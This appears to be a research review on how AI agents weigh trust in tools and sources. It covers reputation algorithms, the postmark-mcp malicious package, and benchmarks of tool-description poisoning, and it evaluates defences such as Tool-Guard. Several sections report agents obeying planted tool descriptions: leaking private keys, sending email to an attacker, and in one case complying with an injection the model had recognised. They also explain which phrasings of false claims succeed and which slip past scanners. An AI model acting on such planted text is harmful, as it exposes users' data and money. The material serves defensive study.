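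This person could get stuck among colluders who rate only each other. To prevent this, the algorithm sends a fixed share *m* of the visits back to a few pre-trusted peers at every step. If **t** is the list of scores, *C* is the table of ratings, and **p** divides a total of 1 among the pre-trusted peers, the full step is:

**t**(new) = (1 − *m*) × *C*ᵀ**t** + *m* × **p**

An example network has only a registry, the payments publisher and the audit publisher. The registry is pre-trusted, and *m* is 0.2. The registry has had good experiences with the payments publisher only, and the payments publisher rates only the registry. All the trust starts at the registry. The first step leaves 0.20 there and moves 0.80 to the payments publisher. After the second step, the registry has 0.84 and the payments publisher 0.16. The swings get smaller, and the scores settle at the values in the first row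 below.

| Ratings | Registry | Payments publisher | Audit publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry and the payments publisher rate only each other | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| The registry rates the payments publisher, and the two publishers rate only each other | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| The two publishers rate only each other, and the registry rates neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the audit publisher might be paying the payments publisher for its support. The audit publisher's score rises from 0 to 0.36, although the registry has never had a good experience with it. Without the share that returns to the registry, the two publishers would hold all the trust after one step. In the third row, the registry has had no good experience with either publisher, so their praise for each other has no effect.

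The pre-trusted party therefore stops collusion only if the colluders can't get good ratings from honest parties. The scores always add up to 1 and measure only how much each party is trusted relative to the others. An audit publisher with a score of 0.36 does not have a 36% chance of being honest, so the agent can't compare that score with a threshold for acting.

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated networks. When 40% of peers colluded to spread fakes, about 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Most of the remaining fakes came from mistakes by honest peers. Without pre-trusted peers, collusion greatly raised the colluders' scores.

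Colluders did better if they sometimes sent real files. In another simulation, when each colluder mixed real and fake files, the most effective strategy was to send a real file half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Colluders did better still when some acted as "spies", which sent only real files and used the good ratings they earned to vouch for peers that sent only fakes. For about 500 real files sent, this produced around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each colluder mixed real and fake files.

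EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide real files will also rate others honestly, so it uses one score for both. The spies exploit this by providing real files while rating others dishonestly. A host could keep one score for the tools a publisher makes and another for the tools it recommends. A patient spy could still earn a good score for recommendations by first recommending several good tools.

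### Shared sources, changed subjects and false identities

Trust doesn't automatically pass from one party to the next. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope give the usual example in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, where Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Claire, and so Alice trusts Claire. They point out that this assumes Bob recommends Claire to Alice. The payments publisher might use the audit tool on its own test accounts without thinking it safe for customers' invoices. An agent that knew only that the publisher used the tool would be wrong to treat this as a recommendation.

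*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes how trust weakens as it passes between people and how it depends on the subject. Someone might accept professional advice from a contact on LinkedIn but not financial advice from a contact on Instagram. The discounting formulas don't account for a change of subject. If the registry is good at spotting malicious code and reports that a tool follows accounting rules, the agent can still multiply 0.8 by 0.9, but the result is meaningless.

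Two chains can also share a link. Suppose the agent learned of two reviewers from the same registry, and both approve the audit tool. The registry is reliable with probability 0.8 and each reviewer with probability 0.9, all independently, so each chain holds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the agent treated the chains as independent, it would calculate the probability that at least one holds as 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. But both chains fail if the registry is unreliable, so the correct probability is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.79.

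Maurer's model gets this right because it considers every combination of initial statements that might be valid, instead of scoring each chain separately. Alice's confidence in a conclusion is the total probability of the combinations from which she could derive it. The model can also represent two reviewers who work for the same organisation and may be dishonest together. This is harder in practice, because ten reviewers can be honest or dishonest in 1,024 combinations, and somebody would have to supply a probability for each.

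An attacker can also create many false identities (a Sybil attack). EigenTrust gives newcomers a chance to build a reputation by choosing peers with a score of zero as the source for 10% of downloads. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of new peers, send one fake file from each and then replace that peer with another, so honest newcomers would hardly ever be chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers read distorted text in an image, but current AI models can do this, so a host would need another barrier, such as a registration fee.

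In subjective logic, a small change to the discounting formulas determines whether this attack works. The standard version uses *b*₁, the agent's belief in the source, which is zero for a stranger, so reports from a thousand strangers have no effect. One variant replaces *b*₁ with the probability P, which is one half for a stranger at the base rate used above. If a stranger then claims to be certain that a server is good, its report counts as much as two good experiences. Cumulative fusion of a thousand such reports gives a belief of 0.999.

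### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, someone published postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The tool let AI assistants send emails through Postmark, an email delivery service. One line of code, added later, sent copies of users' messages to an outside address.

The claim that the package had fifteen clean releases first appeared in a report by Koi, a security company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates that report to 25 September and attributes the claim to it. Postmark's own statement also said that the package had "built trust over 15 versions". These accounts probably count as one source. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a database of malicious packages, also gives 1.0.16 as the first harmful version but doesn't say how many clean ones preceded it. Koi describes the clean versions as 1.0.0 to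 1.0.15, which would make sixteen if the developer released every number.

The postmark-mcp package had a clean record for only about two days before it turned harmful. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi's report nevertheless gives the impression that developers had relied on the tool for a long time, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before turning harmful. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, and Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is based on a guess that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use.

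If an agent had calculated an opinion of the package just before version 1.0.16, with a prior weight of 2 and a base rate of one half, the result would have depended on what it counted as evidence.

| Evidence | Belief | Probability of good conduct next time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 clean releases | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 2 clean days | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 500 emails sent without an error (an invented figure) | 0.996 | 0.998 |

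The publisher controlled the number of releases and could have issued fifty in an afternoon. Counting emails instead of releases would have been even worse, because the harmful version still delivered each message and reported success. An agent would have recorded every stolen email as a good experience, so its trust would have kept rising during the theft. Even after the theft was discovered, adding one harmful release to the fifteen clean ones would have lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.89.

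More data wouldn't fix this, because the formula assumes a fixed rate of good conduct. A publisher planning a theft has as much reason as an honest one to issue clean releases first, so those releases are weak evidence of honesty. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in EigenTrust, which doesn't address a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads and a real file otherwise. Maurer suggests letting confidence decline with time, but this wouldn't have helped when the record was only two days old.

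Other evidence was available. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security scan of version 1.0.18, lists one contributor, no declared source code repository and no other public packages that depended on it. Many honest new packages would look the same, so these were reasons for caution, not proof of theft. A stronger warning sign was that Postmark had an official server with the same name on GitHub but had never published it on npm. In PGP's terms, a user who checked only whether the publisher had a good record had not checked whether the package was really Postmark's.

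A host could also stop carrying a record over from one release to the next. Snyk found that the added line was the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. Experience with version 1.0.15 was good evidence about that version's code, which a hash can identify exactly, but much weaker evidence about what the publisher would add next.

### Trust formulas in recent AI research

*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) applies subjective logic inside a neural network. It attaches an opinion to each input and each learned parameter. It discounts the opinion of an input by the opinion of the parameter that processes it, then fuses the results from layer to layer to produce an opinion of the network's output. In tests, it flagged accurate predictions that depended on parameters learned from corrupted data. It also detected images that an attacker had altered with a small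 patch, without advance information about the patch's appearance.

The team used averaging fusion between layers because cumulative fusion would make the system more certain whenever a layer had more inputs, even if the extra inputs added no independent evidence. A host that combined dozens of registry listings would face the same problem.

PaTAS assesses predictions, and Song and Barber survey trust between people on social networks. Neither work measures whether a language-model agent would choose tools better with these formulas, so both are weak evidence for using the formulas in agents. The large benefit reported for EigenTrust comes from simulated file sharing, where a user who got a fake file usually only had to download another. If a host uses such scores, ordinary code should calculate and apply them, because models often fail to use a track record even when it is in their context.

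## What agents do with claims in tool descriptions

An agent that uses none of these trust formulas relies on its model's judgement of the text it reads. Since 2025, researchers have tested that judgement by putting false claims in tool descriptions and recording what agents do.

### How one tool's description changes the use of another

*MCP Security Notification* (Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, Invariant Labs, 2025) describes two early demonstrations using the coding agent Cursor and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding two numbers. In one, the tool's description told the agent to read the user's private keys and copy them into an extra input, supposedly because the tool would not work otherwise. Cursor complied. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full input.

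In the other demonstration, Cursor was also connected to a trusted email server. The adding tool's description contained a false claim that a technical problem required the email tool to send all messages to one particular address, and that the system would work out the real recipient afterwards. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker. The attack worked without the adding tool running, and the only sign in the log was the recipient field of the email call.

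Invariant Labs calls this tool shadowing. The false claim gave the agent a reason to deviate from the user's instructions in a way that seemed to serve the user's purpose. If email really had to pass through that address, sending it there would have been helpful. To avoid the mistake, the agent had to notice that the publisher of a tool for adding numbers has no authority to say how someone else's email tool works.

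There are many variants. Shen and colleagues describe one in which the agent adds a BCC recipient to each email, and another in which planted text shifts the agent's goals over many interactions.

Cutting off a malicious server doesn't help once the agent has read its tool description. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows this in a simplified formal model, where the harmful call goes to the trusted email server, which is still reachable. A stricter barrier would block every tool except the one that emails the recipient the user chose. But it would have to take effect as soon as the agent read the descriptions, at the start of the session, and the agent could then do little else.

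### How often agents act on false claims

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a larger scale, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They added a poisoned tool to the list in the agent's prompt, then gave the agent an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called one of the legitimate tools to do the harm. The 1,348 cases used three kinds of false claim.

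| False claim in the description | Average success |
|---|---|
| Another tool must run before this one | 36.7% |
| Another tool must run before any action of a certain kind, such as creating a file | 26.7% |
| A legitimate tool needs a different input, such as another recipient for an email | 46.7% |

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the agent ignored the false claim.

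The form of a claim strongly affected whether agents acted on it. Wang and colleagues also filled tool descriptions with malicious commands from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that hides instructions in tool results. Against the model Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, these commands succeeded only 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the team's own descriptions. The team's explanation is that a bare command gives the agent no occasion to act, whereas their descriptions stated when to take a step and gave a plausible reason for it. Adding phrases that demanded attention or told the model to ignore earlier instructions raised success by less than three percentage points. An effective false claim therefore closely resembles a true claim about the order in which to use tools, which also includes a condition and a reason.

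All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. The study ran 45 attack scenarios through 12 frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models.

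| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the researchers' collecting server in 255 of the 2,113 successful runs. Most successes were calls aimed at the attacker without a confirmed theft, partly because many of the malicious tools only recorded the call and sent nothing further. The scenarios also mixed claims about other tools with other kinds of planted instructions, including some in MCP's safety labels, so the rates measure general susceptibility to poisoned tool information.

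Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The 2026 results show that greater capability does not inevitably make models more vulnerable. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its previous generation, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2, which had a rate of 21.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is each company's investment in safety training. They note that their scenarios came from published attacks, so some models may have seen similar ones in training.

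In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a planted instruction but still made the harmful tool call.

A low score in this benchmark also doesn't prove that a model judges claims well, because none of the 45 scenarios tested whether an agent would follow a true and useful claim about another tool. A model that ignored all such claims would score as well as one that could tell true claims from false ones.

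The frameworks offered little protection. All twelve passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them, and in nine of them attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. The researchers reported the problem to four organisations, none of which accepted it as theirs to fix. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what a server provides, and Microsoft replied that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted.

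### Five defences against a false "run this first"

*Think Twice Before You Act* tests whether existing defences stop cross-tool description poisoning. The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four suites that cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They altered the descriptions of 40% to 50% of the tools in each suite, choosing tools the tasks rarely use. Each altered description contained a false claim that a sensitive tool had to run first. In the banking suite, for example, checking a balance supposedly required a payment to the attacker.

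The planner, the model that chooses each step, was GPT-4o. In one set of runs without a defence, it took the harmful step in 42% of tasks. The rate was 90% for travel and 5% for office work. The attack also reduced how often the agent completed the user's own task, from 80% to 44%.

The table gives the results for each defence. The last two columns show how often the agent completed the user's task with the defence switched on.

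| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the planner to ignore extra instructions in descriptions | 42% | 20% | 76% | 65% |
| Remove tools that don't fit the task | 42% | 10% | 69% | 56% |
| Repeat the user's request after every tool call | 39% | 43% | 86% | 58% |
| DRIFT | 21% | 25% | 68% | 44% |
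| Progent | 32% | 20% | 43% | 13% |

DRIFT and Progent restrict the agent's tool calls with security rules they generate. The researchers gave these two defences a harder test by adding text meant to mislead the part that generates the rules. Each defence also has its own baseline, so the fairest comparison is within a row. One task accounts for about one percentage point, so the small rises for DRIFT and for repeating the request could be due to chance.

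Removing irrelevant tools gave the best protection, but it also removed some tools the agent needed, and task completion without an attack fell from 78% to 69%. Progent reduced attacks less and made the agent fail most of its tasks.

Most earlier defences were designed for malicious text in a tool's result, which reaches the agent only after it calls that tool. A tool description is in the agent's context from the start and stays there. Repeating the user's request reminds the planner of its goal but doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the goal requires an extra payment.

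### Why scanning for mentions of other tools fails

*Think Twice Before You Act* gives two objections to having the host scan descriptions before the model sees them and reject any that mention another publisher's tool. Many such mentions are legitimate, as when a verification tool is meant to run before a transfer. A description can also influence the use of another tool without naming it, for instance by setting a rule for "any financial operation".

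Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that legitimately referred to another tool on the same server, such as one recommending a different tool for reading text files. Some of the attacks it missed were written in another language or phrased as a statement of policy.

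An alarm from this scanner is weak evidence. If each scenario counts as one description, the scanner flags 44% of malicious descriptions and 7.2% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6. If one description in a thousand is malicious, an alarm raises the probability that a description is malicious from 0.1% to only about 0.6%. A host could inspect flagged tools more closely, but if it blocked them all, nearly all of them would be harmless.

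### Tool-Guard

The remedy in *Think Twice Before You Act*, called Tool-Guard, lets all the tools stay but limits which descriptions the planner can read together. It repeats the following steps:

1. Tool-Guard keeps two lists of tools, called "influenced" and "others". At the start, every tool is in "others".
2. The planner proposes the next call twice, each time with the descriptions from only one list. It can also answer that no tool in that list is suitable.
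3. If only one of the plans contains a call, Tool-Guard selects it. If both do, it chooses by a fixed rule or at random.
4. Before the call runs, a language model makes two checks. The alignment check tests whether the tool could help with the user's task, either directly or as a preparatory step. The grounding check tests whether the inputs come from the user's request or from earlier results.
5. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to "influenced" and the planner tries again. The same tool call gets at most three attempts.

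Suppose a weather tool's description falsely requires a money transfer to a certain account before each forecast. The planner proposes the transfer, but the account number appears in neither the user's request nor any earlier result, so the grounding check fails and the transfer tool moves to the "influenced" list. The planner now considers transfers without seeing the weather tool's description, so it no longer has a reason to make this one. Tool-Guard doesn't need to identify the false description, and the transfer tool is still available if the user wants to pay someone.

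With GPT-4o, the defence reduced attack success from 43% to 2%. The agent completed 72% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 76% without the defence, and 59% under attack, up from 55%. With the defence, attack success was about 1% or lower for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Gemini 2.5 models.

The researchers measured token use and running time with GPT-4o-mini. With no attack, the defence increased the tokens needed to run all the tasks by 45%, from 0.84 million to 1.22 million. DRIFT, Progent and repeating the request each needed about 3 million or more. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long with the defence as without it.

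Another test kept the checks but removed the separate lists. Attack success was still 2%, but the agent completed only 56% of tasks when it wasn't under attack and 27% when it was. The protection therefore came almost entirely from the checks. Separating the descriptions helped the agent find another way to do the task after a check rejected its plan.

The checks may not do so well against a careful thief. Under the grounding check's instructions, the model should accept a call unless its inputs show clear signs of an attacker, and the account number in the paper's sample attack begins with "EVIL". A real thief would use an ordinary account number. But attack success with GPT-4o-mini stayed near zero when the researchers reversed this default, and it rose only to 2% when they automatically refined the false descriptions to get past the checks.

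The separation may also have been weaker than the design requires. The paper describes two isolated queries, but the planning prompt in its appendix includes both lists, with an instruction to choose from one.

Tool-Guard would probably not stop the audit tool in the payments example. An audit looks like a reasonable step before a payment, so the call should pass the alignment check. It should also pass the grounding check, because the payee and amount come from the employee's request. Neither check tests whether the audit publisher should receive this information. Tool-Guard is better suited to attacks like the one on Cursor's email, where the attacker's address came only from a tool description.

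### What a separated planner loses when a dependency is real

Suppose the verification tool really must run before a transfer, and only its own description contains this rule. If an earlier suspicious call has moved the transfer tool to the "influenced" list, the planner won't see the rule when it considers a transfer and may send the money without verifying the user's identity. Tool-Guard's checks probably wouldn't flag the transfer, because the user asked for it and supplied the details.

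The loss is smaller when the planner can discover the dependency another way. If the later tool needs a value from the earlier one, the planner can check the later tool's required inputs and see what is missing. A dependency on an earlier action is harder to see in advance. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) uses a server with 14 tools, including one that creates a component and others that add parts to it. Later calls may depend on earlier ones. An agent that tried to add a part to a component that didn't exist would probably receive an error and could correct itself. If an agent broke a company rule about identity checks when making a transfer, the transfer might succeed without anyone being alerted.

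Tool-Guard can also separate whole servers instead of single tools. All 14 hardware tools would stay together, and the planner would still see how they relate. The planner would lose only the claims that one server makes about another's tools. Most of those claims come from publishers with no authority to make them, but a few may express the employer's own rules, for example if the finance department runs the audit server.

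To protect such rules, the host could keep confirmed dependencies in a separate record and show them to the planner whichever list it is using. The employer could supply some of them, and *Contract2Tool* (2026) studies how to learn others from observable evidence about the tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* reports no test in which a task required a true claim about another tool, so its drop from 76% to 72% in completed tasks is a poor guide to how much separation would reduce task completion in a company with many such rules.

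### Descriptions that promote their own tool

A publisher can also influence an agent without asking it to do anything harmful. A description that calls its tool the best available implies that every competing tool is worse. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such claims affect which tool a model chooses. They gave a model a request and two tools that could each handle it, identical except for an edit to one description. Because models tend to pick the first tool in a list, the team tested every pair in both orders. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

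The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool, with advice to use it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A claim that OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| A claim of over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
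| An example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All of these, with a longer description | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The team then compared the edits on ten models. The claim of superiority worked on all of them, most strongly on OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. When the edited description competed with the original, o4-mini correctly used the promoted tool in 87% of cases and the original in none.

A very small change in belief could have produced these ratios, so they don't mean that the models strongly believed the claims. The tools were identical, and a model had no reason other than the claims to prefer one. If an agent always picks the tool it thinks is more likely to be better, raising its probability for one tool from 0.50 to 0.51 is enough to make it pick that tool every time. The claims should have less effect when one tool is clearly more suitable.

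Even so, the practical effect can be large. Many publishers offer tools for the same job, and whichever one the agent selects receives the user's data and perhaps a fee. An honest publisher that writes a modest description may lose most of its usage to a competitor with an identical tool. Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They recommend giving agents a record of each tool's past behaviour, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Like any other reputation system, this record would have to withstand false ratings and patient colluders.

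### Separating the effects of names, descriptions and inputs

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) studies which parts of a tool's listing affect a model's choice. In its data on 367,174 MCP tools, similar tools often differ in their parameters, the named inputs a tool accepts. For example, 169 tools called "send_email" used 78 different sets of parameters.

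They then tested five models from 2026 on five tasks, such as sending an email, checking the weather and placing an order. Each model received a request and two, three or five suitable tools. The tools differed in only one respect, which was the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. The researchers varied the order of the tools and analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of how people choose between options:

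P(the model chooses tool *i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if tool *i* has the version under test and 0 if it has the alternative. The number *γ*ᵢ measures the advantage of the tool's place in the list, and *β* measures the effect of the version. After allowing for position, the model is *e*^*β* times as likely to choose a tool with the tested version as one with the alternative. For instance, when GPT-5.4 mini chose an email tool, *β* was 1.37 for a fuller description, so the model was about four times as likely to choose the tool that had it.

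The table summarises the results with three tools. An effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns use only the clear effects and ignore their direction. Li and colleagues give the medians for server names and parameters, and the other two medians follow from their published estimates.

| What differed | Clear effects | Median size of *β* | Change in relative likelihood |
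|---|---|---|---|
| Server name, common or less common | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 4 times |
| Tool name, common or less common | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 2 times |
| Description, with or without an explanation of inputs or results | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 6 times |
| Parameters, common or less common form | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 46 times |

All 21 clear effects of descriptions favoured the fuller version. These descriptions explained how to use the tool and didn't claim it was better than others, so the study doesn't show whether 2026 models still respond to boasts as GPT-4.1 did.

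Parameters have a large effect, apparently because of what they suggest about a tool. When the researchers renamed one tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id", models chose that tool in at most 10% of two-tool trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was renamed "receiver". An email request contains an address, but "recipient_id" suggests that the tool needs some other identifier. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field.

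When the tools differed only in a name, the models often chose by position in the list. In the test with two tools for placing an order, all five models chose the first one at least 92% of the time. A host that always lists the same publisher first may therefore send it most of the calls, whatever the descriptions contain. Shuffling the list would spread this advantage among publishers, but each choice would still depend on position.

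A real difference in function overrode this habit. When the task was to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second.

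## What agents do when text vouches for a source

Publishers mostly use tool descriptions to promote their own tools, but the documents, search results and stored notes that an agent reads can also vouch for other sources. A page may state that a data provider is right 90% of the time, and a company may ask an assistant to remember it as a trusted source. Even the name at the top of an article affects how much a model believes the text.

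### Governments, newspapers and strangers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose between two sources that contradict each other. They used fictional people, buildings, companies and events so that no model could know the answer from its training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables. The two tables in a pair described the same fictional thing but differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality. One table might name a made-up government agency as its source and the other a made-up newspaper. The model then answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed fact.

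Models also have preferences that have nothing to do with sources, such as picking whichever table comes first. The team therefore showed every pair in both orders, asked each question with and without source names, and measured the difference:

source preference = P(*A*, sources named) − P(*A*, no sources named)

P(*A*) is the probability the model assigns to the answer in table *A*. A positive result means the model favors *A*'s source over *B*'s.

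All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals (named people and social media users) last. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

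Some of this is reasonable, since a civil registry is probably more reliable about a person's nationality than a random account is. But the models had only a name or a number, with no record of how often the source had been right. Anyone can type an agency's name above a table or write down a follower count.

When the team asked the models directly which source was more credible, the models' answers often differed from their behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated a stronger preference for a source than their behaviour showed. In 38, they said one source was more credible but favoured the other in practice. A company that wants to know how its agent weighs sources therefore has to test the agent's choices.

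### When repetition outweighs the source

The ranking no longer held when the weaker source's answer appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against a social media answer repeated in three ways. The likelihood ratios in the table below are rough conversions, assuming the model started at even odds and moved towards the repeated answer.

| What the team added to the first account's table | Average shift in preference | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
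|---|---|---|
| The same table again, from a second account | 33.9 points | 5.2 |
| A second account's name above the first table | 6.2 points | 1.3 |
| The same table again, from the same account | 30.0 points | 4.0 |

A copy from the same account adds no evidence, so its ratio should be about 1. A second account that checked the fact independently should have a higher ratio, and that ratio should be the same whether the account's name appears above its own table or a shared one. Instead, the models' answers shifted a lot when a copy was added without a new name and hardly at all when a second name was added, so the models were mainly responding to the amount of text. With the extra table, all 13 models preferred the social media answer to the government's.

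An instruction to assess each source and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

Some systems rely on agreement between documents by design. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, convert each retrieved document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, λᵢ, and score its credibility by how close it is to an unseen "true" document, λ*:

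*s*ᵢ = 1 / E[‖λᵢ − λ*‖²]

The method estimates these distances from the distances between the documents, so a document scores well if it resembles most of the others. On one set of questions, the method raised the accuracy of the model Mistral 7B from 60.3% to 63.5%. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable documents can get high scores when they make up more than half of the results, but expect this to be rare. Someone could cause it on purpose by publishing many copies of a page.

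Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the effect of repetition by training. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and trained the copy (the student) to match the original (the teacher). The training minimised this quantity:

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term trains the student to answer a prompt containing a repeated table as the teacher would answer the same prompt without the repeat.

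The model was trained only on newspapers and named people as sources, then tested on government agencies and social media accounts. When a government table competed with an unattributed one, repetition shifted the original model by 45.9 points and the trained model, which was also prompted to consider credibility, by 9.6 points, a 79.2% reduction. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the trained model kept 72.5% of it. In the social media comparison, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

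A model can therefore learn to ignore copies and still tell which source is better. The evidence comes from one small model that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Schuster and colleagues point out that a program could have deleted the duplicate tables in this simple setting. That would be much harder on the web, where copies differ in wording.

### A stated accuracy with nothing behind it

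Suppose the paying agent reads a claim on a web page that the audit publisher's fraud warnings have been right 90% of the time. The page includes no data, and the agent cannot check the figure.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested recent models on claims of this kind. They gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong answer that another model rated most plausible.

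In one experiment, a false claim came from an independent source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. Models followed the claim more often when the stated accuracy was higher. Another experiment changed only who made the claim. An expert, a textbook or several agreeing sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's opinion did, and the user's opinion had more effect than an unnamed third person's. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the one from whichever seemed more trustworthy.

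A sound listener would also respond to a higher accuracy, if it were real. Take a question with ten options and a source that is right with probability *q* and otherwise picks evenly among the nine wrong answers. The likelihood ratio for the answer it names, compared with any other single answer, is:

*q* / [(1 − *q*)/9]

The last column of the table covers the case where half of all such accuracy figures are made up by people who name an answer regardless of whether it is right.

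| Stated accuracy | Likelihood ratio if the figure is true | Likelihood ratio if half of such figures are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 9 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 81 | 9 |

A source that is right only 20% of the time still provides some evidence, because a blind guess would be right 10% of the time. If the agent considers the other nine answers equally likely, it should switch to the source's answer when the source's accuracy is higher than the agent's confidence in its own answer. An agent that is 80% sure should switch to the answer of a source that really is right 90% of the time. If half of the accuracy figures are invented, it should switch only when it is less than 50% sure.

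The models were right to give more weight to a source that seemed more accurate. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct, and a model that sees one question can't discover that its 90% source is wrong. But the accuracy figure is itself a third-party claim, so models should discount it too. None of the source experiments gave models a track record, so they don't show whether models would trust a documented 90% more than an unsupported one.

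### Why less deference also means less updating

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and they usually explain it as seeking approval. Shapira and colleagues tested this explanation by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models seem to have treated the user's opinion as information about the answer and given it too much weight.

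The team then measured how often models adopted suggestions from users and from sources that seemed reliable. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Neither model adjusted very much to who was speaking: Opus 5 tended to reject what sources said, while Sonnet 5 tended to accept it. If the two halves of the questions count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of those sources' errors. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone because such a test doesn't count the correct information a model rejects.

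Attempts to reduce sycophancy had the same side effect, lowering adoption of the credible source's answer along with the user's. The researchers added prompts that warned models about deferring to the user and didn't mention other sources. In two open-weight models, they also altered the internal activity directly. The correlation between the drops in adoption of the two answers was 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness had a similar side effect, discarding most of the helpful advice too.

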